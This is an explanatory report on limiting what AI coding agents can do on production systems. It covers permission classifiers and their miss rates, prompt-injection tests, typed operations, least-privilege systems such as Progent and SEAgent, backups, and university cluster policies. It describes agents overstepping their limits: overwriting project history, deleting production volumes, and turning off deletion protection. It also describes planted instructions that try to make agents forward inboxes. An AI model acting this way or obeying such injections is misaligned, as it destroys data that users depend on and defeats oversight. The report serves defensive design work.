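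In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, someone had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

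Later results look better, but they come from different tests.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real over-eager actions, March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the tester study, August 2026 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, August 2026 | 12% before changes, 7% after |

The 7% from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, covers both attacks it had shown to Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, and others it had kept back. Among those kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real work. Anthropic hasn't repeated the test on real over-eager actions with a larger sample. The miss rate on such actions is the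 figure a company with a production database would most want to know.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex, a separate agent that takes over approvals when Codex needs to leave its sandbox. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of over-eager actions. OpenAI measured safety partly on synthetic data because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous cases, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

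Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than the classifier. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wants more independent confirmation.

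Some independent work exists. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested auto mode soon after its release.

### Harmful actions in real sessions

Anthropic's most relevant comparison for production systems is between manual approval and auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how clearly the user had asked for the action. Unrequested harm of level 7 or above appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

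@IT repeats these percentages without mentioning that they cover only sessions Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review. The share of all sessions in which an agent damaged production must be far lower.

The condition also weakens the comparison. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then harmful sessions make up 6.3% (12/190) of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% (12/500) of the flagged automatic ones, although both modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have switched to manual approval because they were working on production. The result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is stronger evidence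 because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

### Manual checks for sensitive work

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about companies that use the feature, gives the example of Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business software company Gusto. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. He normally works in auto mode, but he turns it off and checks each action by hand when a session involves Terraform, AWS or direct requests to live systems.

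Kunsman weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. His account of this habit is anecdotal and comes from a promotional article. But unlike the paid testers, an engineer in his position has good reasons to read the prompt, because he knows the systems, will have to repair them, and has chosen when to pay attention.

Claude Code users now have to choose manual mode deliberately. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this. It recommends manual mode for sensitive work.

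### Fewer and more specific approvals

If routine prompts wear people out, rarer ones should get more attention. Fewer prompts also save time. At 33 seconds each, the time people took with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewing all 10,000 actions in the earlier example would take 92 hours. Reviewing the 57 or so that the classifier blocks would take about half an hour, but the reviewer wouldn't see the three dangerous ones it missed. A company can catch some of those by sending every production change to a person, whatever the classifier decides.

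Asking for approval less often may not be enough on its own, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The last group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

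| Who decided | Average prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who got fewer prompts didn't block more actions. Those who wrote rules set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", and when prompted, they approved 133 of 199 excessive actions. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so if a company already knows that no agent should delete a production volume, it should forbid the action outright.

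These numbers are weaker evidence about production than they appear. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone, and some of the excessive ones were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, production approvals should be rare and specific. Even if a request appears only twice a week, the approver can't judge it if it shows only `migrate.sh`.

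### Two-person approval

A company can also require a second person to approve a dangerous change, as Amazon now does for production access. Most software teams already know the practice from pull requests, which usually need another developer's approval before merging. C1, a company that sells access controls, calls this approval a form of multi-party authorisation in *when threat models collide*. Barrett and colleagues note that having a second person check helps to prevent typing errors, and they advise against ever letting one person access user data alone.

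How much a second approver helps depends on how carefully both people look. Suppose two people decide independently and a change needs both to agree:

| Each person's behaviour | Unsafe requests approved by one | Unsafe requests approved by both |
|---|---|---|
| Like the testers in Anthropic's study | 86.4% | 75% |
| Like the volunteers with the best screen | 24.2% | 6% |

Two inattentive approvers still let three-quarters of the dangerous requests through. Two careful ones let far fewer through, but they also refuse more legitimate work. The volunteers with the best screen each approved 85.8% of harmless requests, so two of them would both approve only 74%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, but real colleagues don't. The second may trust the first, and both will miss a danger that the screen doesn't show. None of the studies by Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, or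 Yan tested two-person approval, so its effect on agents' actions remains unmeasured.

The extra work of two-person approval is easy to justify for deleting a database but not for restarting a web server. The rule must also define exactly who counts as the second person. If Maria asks an agent for a change, the agent proposes it under its own account, and Maria approves it, the code repository records two accounts even though only one person has made a decision. The repository or the broker should therefore look up whom the agent was working for and also require approval from another person.

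## Limiting what a connected agent can do, and recovering from damage

Requests are easier to approve when an agent can only ask for small, well-defined actions. An agent with a root shell on `web-03` can restart the checkout service, but it can also delete the server's files, so a person or a classifier has to check every command. A company can instead give the agent a narrower interface than a shell, which prevents most harmful actions.

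### Six alternatives to a full shell

Suppose the checkout service on `web-03` has run out of database connections and needs a restart. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from narrowest to widest.

| Access | What the agent can do about the fault | Work for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Copied logs and metrics | Find the error and recommend a restart, which Maria carries out | Make the copies and remove secrets and personal data |
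| Read-only replica | Check whether new orders have stopped arriving | Run a second database server and choose what agents may read |
| Typed operations | Restart the service through a function that checks the request | Write, test and maintain each operation |
| Forced SSH command | Restart the service with a key that runs only one program | Install a script and a key on each server |
| Reviewed change | Propose a higher connection limit, which a pipeline installs after review | Maintain the pipeline and review each change |
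| Restricted shell | Run approved commands in any order, including the restart | Choose the commands and recheck them after software updates |

An agent that reads copies of logs can't change production or slow it down. But logs often contain customers' names and email addresses, and sometimes passwords. They can also contain text that strangers typed into the website, so a prompt injection could still lead the agent to give Maria bad advice.

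A replica is a second database server that continuously copies the first. A heavy query can slow it down, which matters if the website also reads from it, so agents should have a replica of their own. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can restrict an account to certain columns and give its queries a time limit:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, status, created_at) ON orders TO agent_reader;
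ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The first command keeps customers' names and addresses from the agent. The second sets only a default, which the account can change in its own session, so a separate monitor should cancel long queries. The administrator runs both commands on the main database, and the replica copies them along with the account, so the company also has to block that account from logging in to the main database.

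With a forced command, the SSH server ignores whatever the client asks for and runs one program:

```
Match User checkout-agent
    ForceCommand /usr/local/bin/restart-checkout
    DisableForwarding yes
    PermitTTY no
```

The server gives the program the text of the client's original request. If the program takes a service name from that text, it should check the name against a fixed list and never pass the text to a shell. Only root should be able to edit the program; otherwise, a mistake elsewhere could replace it.

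A pipeline lets an agent propose almost any change without a production credential, so preventing a harmful change depends mostly on how carefully the reviewer checks it. Tests and a review might take half an hour, which is fine for a permanent fix but too slow for a restart while customers can't pay. Many pipelines test a change before anyone reviews it. If the test stage has access to production credentials, unreviewed code can use them, so the company should give those credentials only to the stage that runs after the merge.

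A restricted shell suits unforeseen faults because the agent can combine commands, but it is the hardest of the six to get right. Many ordinary programs, including text editors, can start other programs or write files, so a short list of allowed commands may permit far more than its author intended. The account's rights should be narrow enough that a mistake in the list does little harm.

Most companies will want logs and a replica for diagnosis, a few typed operations for common repairs, and the pipeline for everything else.

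### The same restart, typed and as root

A typed operation is a function with a fixed name, whose arguments accept only certain values. A restart operation could look like this:

```
restart(
  service: "checkout" or "search",
  machine: one name from the inventory,
  ticket:  the number of an open ticket
)
```

The agent supplies three values and can't add a command of its own. The `machine` argument takes one name, so no single request can restart every web server. Suppose the company runs checkout on four machines. The program that receives the request then does the following:

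1. It checks that the machine runs this service, that both the agent and Maria may restart it, and that the ticket concerns it.
2. It checks the other machines. If `web-03` still works, at least three others must work too. If `web-03` has already failed, a restart takes nothing away from customers, so this check passes. Without that exception, the rule would forbid restarts during a total outage, when they are most useful.
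3. It refuses if another restart of checkout is under way or ended less than five minutes ago.
4. It saves the recent logs and memory figures, because a restart can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.
5. It runs one fixed command, `systemctl restart checkout.service`.
6. It waits up to a minute for a test purchase to succeed. If the purchase fails, it blocks further restarts for this ticket and alerts Maria.

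The five-minute limit should apply to all agents together, since ten agents could each keep to a personal limit and still restart everything at once. An agent that wrongly restarted all four machines would then need at least 15 minutes, long enough for someone to notice. The log entry records the reason and the result as well as the action:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-03T10:04:12Z",
  "agent": "checkout-helper-7", "user": "maria", "ticket": 4812,
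  "operation": "restart", "service": "checkout", "machine": "web-03",
  "decision": "allowed", "before": "failing", "after": "working"
}
```

An agent with a root shell can get the same result by typing `systemctl restart checkout`, and the company doesn't have to prepare anything. The two approaches differ when something goes wrong.

| | Typed operation | Root shell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names the wrong machine | The program refuses if checkout doesn't run there | The command runs wherever the agent is connected |
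| The agent repeats the restart | It has to wait five minutes | It can repeat the restart at once, on every server it can reach |
| The agent wants to delete a table to free connections | No such operation exists | The command may work |
| An investigator reads the log | One entry with agent, user, ticket and result | A root session and perhaps a command history, which root can edit |
| The restart doesn't help | The agent has to ask a person | The agent can keep investigating |

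The last row is a drawback. If the disk is full, `restart` doesn't help, and somebody has to log in or write another operation. A company can look through last year's tickets to see which repairs come up often enough to justify writing an operation for them.

The checks belong in the program that performs the restart, because agent frameworks may not make them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but common default settings then allow every call to those tools, whatever values the model supplies.

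### Google's Zero Touch Production

Google had already built something similar for its engineers. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), the Google book that contains the chapter by Barrett and colleagues, describes a programme called Zero Touch Production. Instead of engineers typing commands directly on servers, every change to production has to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism.

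One way to limit damage is to put a safe proxy, a program that screens commands, between the engineer and production. The proxy checks who sent a command and what the command would do, logs the request, and can require a second person's approval. It can also apply a change such as a restart gradually, so that a mistake affects only a few servers. Google put such a proxy in front of existing command-line tools without rewriting them. Some of these tools could stop many servers if an engineer selected the wrong ones. Google estimated that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

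The idea also works for agents because the proxy checks each request regardless of who or what wrote it. Google wanted protection from typing errors, faulty scripts and stolen accounts, and an agent can cause the same kinds of damage. But an agent may try 20 variations of a refused command in a minute, so the proxy should also limit how many refused requests it can make. A rule that lets trusted engineers add free text to a command may also be too loose for an agent.

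If a proxy breaks, nobody can repair production through it, so a company needs several copies and an emergency route around it. A proxy that held a powerful account would also attract attackers. Google's version passes on the caller's identity and acts with the caller's rights, which avoids creating a new confused deputy.

### Rules written for each task

Even a well-designed set of operations includes more than most tasks need. An agent repairing checkout, for example, doesn't need to restart the search service. Excess rights are common in practice. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590 of 68,312 "skills" (almost 10%), the bundles of instructions and scripts that people add to agents, were over-privileged.

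*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against rules for the current task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so a language model proposes rules that permit reading mail and posting messages. These rules need approval because they add rights. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and the program applies this change automatically because it only removes rights. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the program blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

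A language model writes the rules, but an SMT solver determines whether an update adds rights. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. To be safe, the solver has to look for any call that the new rules permit and the old ones forbid. Replacing `web-03` with `web-04` in a restart rule should therefore count as adding rights, even though the agent can still restart only one machine.

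Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench (ASB). Both tests approved every added right automatically, to imitate a careless user. With a careful human reviewer, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and the reviewer had to decide on only 6% of the updates. According to Shi and colleagues, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

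*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and people often make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the update step to loosen the rules. The approval step helps prevent this only if the approver reads the request.

### The smallest set of permissions

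Progent uses a language model to guess what access a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates this from the agent's planned tool calls and the OAuth scopes each service already defines, which are named groups of operations such as "read mail". It treats a scope that allows more tools as more sensitive, then finds the least sensitive combination of scopes that allows every planned call.

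In a simplified version, let *x* be 1 for each scope the agent gets and 0 for the others, and let *c* be the number of tools a scope covers. The program minimises the sum of *c* × *x*, provided that every tool in the plan belongs to at least one granted scope. Suppose the checkout repair needs to read a log and restart a service. A log scope covers 2 tools, a restart scope covers 3, and an administrator scope covers 12, including both tools in the plan. The sum is 5 for the two small scopes and 12 for the administrator scope, so the program selects the small ones. The user then approves them, much like app permissions on a phone, and MiniScope blocks calls outside them.

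Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by at most 7%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted users for confirmation at rates between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user.

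A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. An agent that needs the checkout logs on `web-03` could use a permission for every log on that machine or one for the checkout logs on every machine, and neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose in such cases and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting tools is a crude way to choose, because an operation that deletes a database counts the same as one that reads its name. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a scope. If the restart scope covers all services, the agent can restart the wrong one.

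### Tracing where an instruction came from

Unlike these two systems, SEAgent takes into account what prompted an action. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside content to a sensitive tool that changes something.

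SEAgent stopped every attack in two test sets, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.1% of the time in AgentDojo and 80% of the time for one type of attack in InjecAgent.

The effect on ordinary work is less clear. On API-Bank, a test of everyday tool use, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% with SEAgent's memory component switched on. The share fell further on tasks with two tools, from 74.4% to 50.0%, though Ji and colleagues call the average difference modest. With the memory component off, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on some tasks and worse on others.

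SEAgent has weaknesses as a guard for production. It allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks it, so a missing label can leave a dangerous tool unrestricted. SEAgent also assumes that agents overstep only when hostile input tells them to. If an over-eager agent read a local file and then deleted a volume, its actions would match none of the four rules in the tests. SEAgent might also block legitimate work, such as restarting the checkout service after the agent has looked up an error message on the public web.

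The system in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) also depends on knowing where information came from. It hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. For example, `restart` would stay hidden until the ticket system, not a line in a log, had confirmed ticket 4812. In Iyer and Babu's tests, the protection collapsed when an attacker could forge the confirmation. They also say that the system doesn't prevent misuse after a genuine confirmation.

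### A running price for privilege

All these systems decide whether an agent may have a right, but none makes it costly to keep one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose charging for it. An agent starts with a small set of free rights and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowed rights use up a budget that refills slowly. They expire after a set time, or at once if the budget runs out. The cost per minute is

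*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

Each *w* is the power of one borrowed right: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to publish or change things. It is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses the third.

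In the worked example, an agent repairs a public code project. It has read public comments, which are untrusted, so it is charged 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code. After six minutes it also asks for write access. The rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, and the earlier request raises it to 14. The agent finishes in six more minutes and returns both rights, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

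Like a short-lived certificate, the budget can't prevent quick damage. At these weights, an administrator right at 13.5 units a minute would use about 2 of the budget's 600 units in the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took. Under the proposal, rights whose misuse nobody can undo should therefore be forbidden or need approval for each use.

The worked example comes from an illustrative simulation, so nobody knows yet how the full system would perform. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested one part of the idea on eight models, using the same 544 scenarios as Yang and colleagues. They added a privilege class and a price from 1 to 10 to each tool's description, without enforcing anything. Premature use of an over-privileged tool fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information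 in the same format did not produce a similar drop.

On most models, prices alone mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Prices worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer least privilege. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels take little effort to add and are worth having, but an agent that still fails this test half the time also needs enforced limits on which tools it can use.

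### Simulated tools and real servers

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About the same, according to its developers |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | About the same, according to its developers |
| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten applications | The evaluation covered permissions, delay and user effort | The same |
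| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% before, 0% after | Measured on API-Bank instead: 73.0% correct calls before, 68.3% after |
| Elastic least privilege | Illustrative simulation | No test yet | No test yet |

The AgentDojo results are good evidence that rules outside the model can stop planted instructions from triggering tool calls, but they are much weaker evidence about production servers. The tasks involve emails, hotel bookings and bank transfers, and each tool does one thing. An engineer's agent often has a single tool, the shell, that can do almost everything. A rule about the shell's arguments has to match patterns in the command text, and such patterns have gaps. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this problem for coding agents with a wrapper that recognises certain commands. It also sets a fixed limit on the whole task's rights before the agent reads any project files.

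Simulated tool failures are also easier to recover from than real ones. In the 544 scenarios, retrying an ordinary tool always works. During a real outage, the ordinary tool may fail ten times because the system behind it is down, and then the powerful tool may be the right choice. Other people are also changing the same servers, and the inventory may be wrong. SEAgent's test with several cooperating agents didn't enforce its rules at all, because language models simulated the tools.

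Blocking a step can prolong an outage in production, though it does no harm in a simulation. Before relying on any of these systems, a company should replay its own past repairs in staging with real tools and count both the harmful and the necessary steps that the rules block. Typed operations make the rules easier to write, because `restart(checkout, web-03)` has two values to check, while a shell command can have any number.

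### Deletions that people can undo

Cloud providers offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks the deletion of a database server until someone turns the setting off. An agent that can change database settings could turn it off to finish its task, so the agent's role shouldn't include that permission. The setting protects only the server itself, so an agent with a database login can still delete tables on it.

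Delayed deletion allows data to be recovered after someone has confirmed the wrong deletion. Railway's delay is 48 hours, so a volume that an agent deletes at six on Friday evening is permanently lost at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. A week would be safer. The provider should alert a person, and agents should have no operation that skips the delay.

The same method works for single records. The application marks a row as deleted, and a nightly job with its own credential removes it after 30 days. This takes more storage, and the company has to choose a delay that fits its legal duties to erase customers' data.

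### Backups under a separate credential

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. At PocketOS, they could delete the backups on the company's volume. It is safer to keep backups in a separate cloud account. Software in that account copies data from production, and no production credential can change the copies. The company can also lock each copy for a fixed period, so even the account's administrators can't delete it early. If an engineer's laptop holds logins for both accounts, an agent running there may reach both, so the backup login should require a hardware key.

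A replica is no substitute for a backup, because it copies a deletion within seconds. The age of the latest backup determines how much data is lost. If the company backs up the database at 03:00 and an agent deletes the orders at 15:00, the company loses twelve hours of orders. If it also copies the database's log of changes every five minutes, it loses at most about five minutes of orders and can restore the database to the moment before the deletion.

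Recovering from damage that goes unnoticed requires older backups. An agent might set the wrong tax rate on thousands of orders, and nobody may notice for three weeks. If the company keeps backups for only 14 days, every remaining backup will contain the error by then.

### Rehearsing a restoration

Until someone has restored a backup, nobody knows whether it works. A useful rehearsal starts with an invented accident, such as a missing table, and an engineer who didn't set up the backups:

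1. The engineer restores the data to an empty, isolated server, never over the live database, because a restoration to the wrong place can destroy what is left.
2. They compare the number of rows and a sample of recent orders with the live system, then start the application against the restored copy.
3. They extract the missing table and practise adding it back without losing orders that arrived after the accident.
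4. They record how long everything took and what they had to look up.

Restoring a backup often takes longer than people expect. Copying 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes per second takes nearly three hours, before any checking. If the business can't be without its order data for that long, it needs a faster method, such as a second server that stays an hour behind the live one.

Agent logs make restoration quicker. If each entry identifies the agent, the operation and the exact record, an engineer can find the point to restore to and list what the agent touched. Without these logs, the engineer has to work out the extent of the damage from the data.

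A large company can't rehearse recovering all its data at once, so Meta is starting with data that agents have permission to update or delete. It expects its restrictions on agents to fail sometimes. For example, the owner of an important data store may give an agent access because it saves so much time. Meta thinks agents will increase the need for reliable recovery.

A smaller company can make the same list from its access policies, starting with the stores whose loss would do the most damage. Stores that only engineers can change should come next, because an agent may run with an engineer's credentials.

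## What published rules allow and forbid

Companies seldom publish their rules for agents, but universities and computing centres do, probably because thousands of researchers have to follow them. Most of the rules compared here are therefore for shared research clusters, which are sets of connected computers on which many people run calculations. Users log in to a few shared machines, called login nodes. A scheduler, usually a program called Slurm, assigns their larger jobs to other machines, called compute nodes.

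Cluster operators worry mostly that one user's agent will slow the system down or delete another group's data, while an online shop has more reason to worry about its customers' orders. But a cluster is a production system for the researchers who depend on it, and a company can copy many of its controls.

### A reused login at MIT CSAIL

MIT CSAIL lets its members use any agent they like but controls how the agent connects. All SSH connections to `*.csail.mit.edu` pass through a jump host and require DUO, a second login check that a person has to answer. An agent can't do that, so the user opens the connection first:

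1. The user connects to a CSAIL machine through the jump host and answers the DUO prompt.
2. The SSH client keeps this connection open and creates a socket, a file that lets other SSH commands on the same computer use the connection.
3. The user checks that the connection is live, then starts the agent.
4. The agent's own connections go through the open one, even to other CSAIL machines, and nobody sees another prompt.

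With CSAIL's example settings, the shared connection closes after 30 minutes without use. For a longer task, the user can leave a session open in another window.

The agent acts on the CSAIL machines as the user. Answering the DUO prompt proves that a person was present when the connection opened, but not that they approved a command the agent sent two hours later.

The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, recommend policy wording to the university that would let agents use only access methods designed and documented for agents and prohibit them from using a person's login session. Wharton would prefer a tool server that lets users limit what an agent may do and for how long. The recommended wording is not an adopted rule.

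CSAIL's method is easier to set up because it needs only the ordinary SSH client and the user's existing account, and it may be good enough for sending calculations to a cluster. For a production database, a short-lived certificate in the agent's own name would be better, because a person could still approve the login and the server could apply stricter rules to the agent.

### How an agent locks out an office

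If the shared connection breaks, an agent will usually treat the failure as temporary and retry. MIT CSAIL runs a program called sshguard that blocks the source of repeated failed connections. The first block lasts 2 minutes and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, so the first *n* blocks total 2^(*n*+1) − 2 minutes.

| Block | Length | Total time blocked so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
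| 4th | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 8th | 256 minutes (over 4 hours) | 510 minutes (8.5 hours) |
| 12th | 4,096 minutes (2.8 days) | 8,190 minutes (5.7 days) |

Suppose an agent loses its connection at 18:00, after its user has gone home, and triggers a new block as soon as each one ends. The eighth block starts at about 22:14 and ends at 02:30. The ninth lasts until about 11:00, so the user is still locked out the next morning.

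Because sshguard blocks the address of the machine where the agent runs, not the user's account, it also blocks colleagues whose computers share that address. If 20 people in an office share it, they can lose up to 85 person-hours of access from the eighth block alone.

The loop can start when someone carries a laptop from one network to another, which breaks the shared connection. It can also start when Kerberos tickets, the temporary credentials that CSAIL uses, expire during a long task, which looks like a failed login to an agent. CSAIL provides tools to renew tickets during long sessions and forbids using a script that reads the user's password from a file instead.

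CSAIL also publishes instructions for the agent's instruction file: stop after one failure, don't try another host or a password, and ask the user to reconnect. These are sensible, but they work only if the model follows them. A hook in the agent program could enforce the same rule by checking for a live shared connection before every SSH command and refusing the command if there isn't one, so that failed attempts never reach the server.

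### Load on shared servers

Agents can also disrupt a shared system when they are working correctly. Many index a project by reading its whole directory tree, which involves a large number of small file operations. This takes a moment on a laptop, but on a cluster the files are often on a shared network server, where the operations can disrupt other users' work.

MIT CSAIL tells users to start an agent inside the project's own directory, to limit how many files it indexes. Suppose each file takes three requests to index and the file server can handle 20,000 requests per second. A project of 2,000 files needs 6,000 requests, which the server can handle in 0.3 seconds. If the agent starts at the top of a shared tree with 2 million files, it needs 6 million requests, which would take up the server's whole capacity for five minutes.

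CSAIL prefers that users run agents on their laptops and use the cluster only for calculations. Users may also run agents on a workstation, on their group's servers if the group agrees, or on a compute node assigned by Slurm. CSAIL bars agents from two login machines, `slurm-login.csail.mit.edu`, which is only for submitting jobs, and `login.csail.mit.edu`. A script finds and kills agent processes on `slurm-login.csail.mit.edu`, but CSAIL's page mentions no such script for `login.csail.mit.edu`.

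The other centres differ on login nodes. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, lets users start an agent on them and run small programs, but not long or demanding ones. *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, requires any substantial calculation to go through the Slurm scheduler with an explicit time limit, so the scheduler will eventually stop a job that an agent starts and loses track of.

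Agents can also overload the job scheduler. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, warns that agents may query the scheduler, Slurm, too often or submit jobs in a runaway loop. It advises users to avoid running more than one agent at a time.

### Arizona's ban and NERSC's container

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans unattended agents from the university's clusters. It defines an autonomous workflow as one in which an agent keeps acting, without human approval for each action, until it reaches a goal or condition set by the user. One of its examples is an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats, which is how many people use coding agents on their own computers.

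The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a shorter page on the same rules, still allows an agent to run commands that the user has explicitly reviewed and approved. The ban doesn't affect ordinary machine learning or chatbots that can't run commands.

The university doesn't accept safeguards that exist only in a prompt or in the agent's instructions, such as telling the agent to be careful or to ask before deleting files. It says agents may behave unpredictably, get around safeguards and take actions that are hard to reconstruct later.

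NERSC permits agents that work under a user's direction. It reminds users that an agent has the same permissions they do, and that they shouldn't let it do anything they wouldn't do themselves. It recommends a mode in which the agent can write only inside its working directory. If the agent needs files from shared project storage, the user should copy them into that directory so that a mistake damages only the copy.

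This mode limits only what the agent can change, so the agent can still read any file the user can, including data shared by other groups. For work without approval prompts, NERSC suggests a container with no network access and read-only access to shared files. An agent in such a container could go through the loop that Arizona bans, but it couldn't delete shared data.

### Settings that a centre installs or publishes

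Arizona and NERSC mostly leave it to users to configure their agents. The University of Southern California's computing centre does more of this for them. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of controls for Claude Code and Codex that is already installed on its two clusters:

- **Instructions:** a file tells the model about the cluster, such as where to store data and how to check a job before submitting it.
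- **Fixed permissions:** settings owned by root forbid some actions, such as reading private SSH keys, and require the user's approval for others. USC has also disabled the mode that skips these prompts.
- **A live check:** a hook examines each shell command and file action, then blocks it, asks the user or allows it. It writes every decision to an audit log.

The hook can apply a different rule on each kind of machine. On a login node, it blocks programs that belong on a compute node and directs the agent to use Slurm. A plain Python script might be a harmless quick test, so the hook requires the user's approval instead of blocking it. The hook also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's directory, even if the file permissions would allow them. The group should still correct those permissions, because the hook doesn't stop a person who types the same command.

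USC CARC ran hundreds of invented tool calls through the hook without executing them and checked each of its decisions. Staff then tried more than 60 real scenarios on the clusters during a maintenance period and adjusted the rules. USC hasn't published how many decisions were wrong, so other centres can copy the method but can't tell how well the rules work.

USC acknowledges that users can still install their own copy of an agent program, and says a hard boundary for the whole cluster also needs network and credential controls.

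Purdue publishes the background files and permission settings for its agents. The settings forbid the most dangerous operations, and users should make the agent ask before it deletes files, overwrites data or changes permissions on shared directories. Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* calls this "proactive engagement, not prohibition" and describes the files as prototypes. Publishing them lets researchers report rules that block legitimate work.

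### Credentials and data that leave the cluster

LUMI's terms of use prohibit users from sharing their credentials, and LUMI counts giving access to an agent on a computer the user doesn't control as sharing. A user may therefore run an agent on their own workstation, where their SSH keys are stored, but may not give a key to an online chatbot or a cloud coding service such as Replit.

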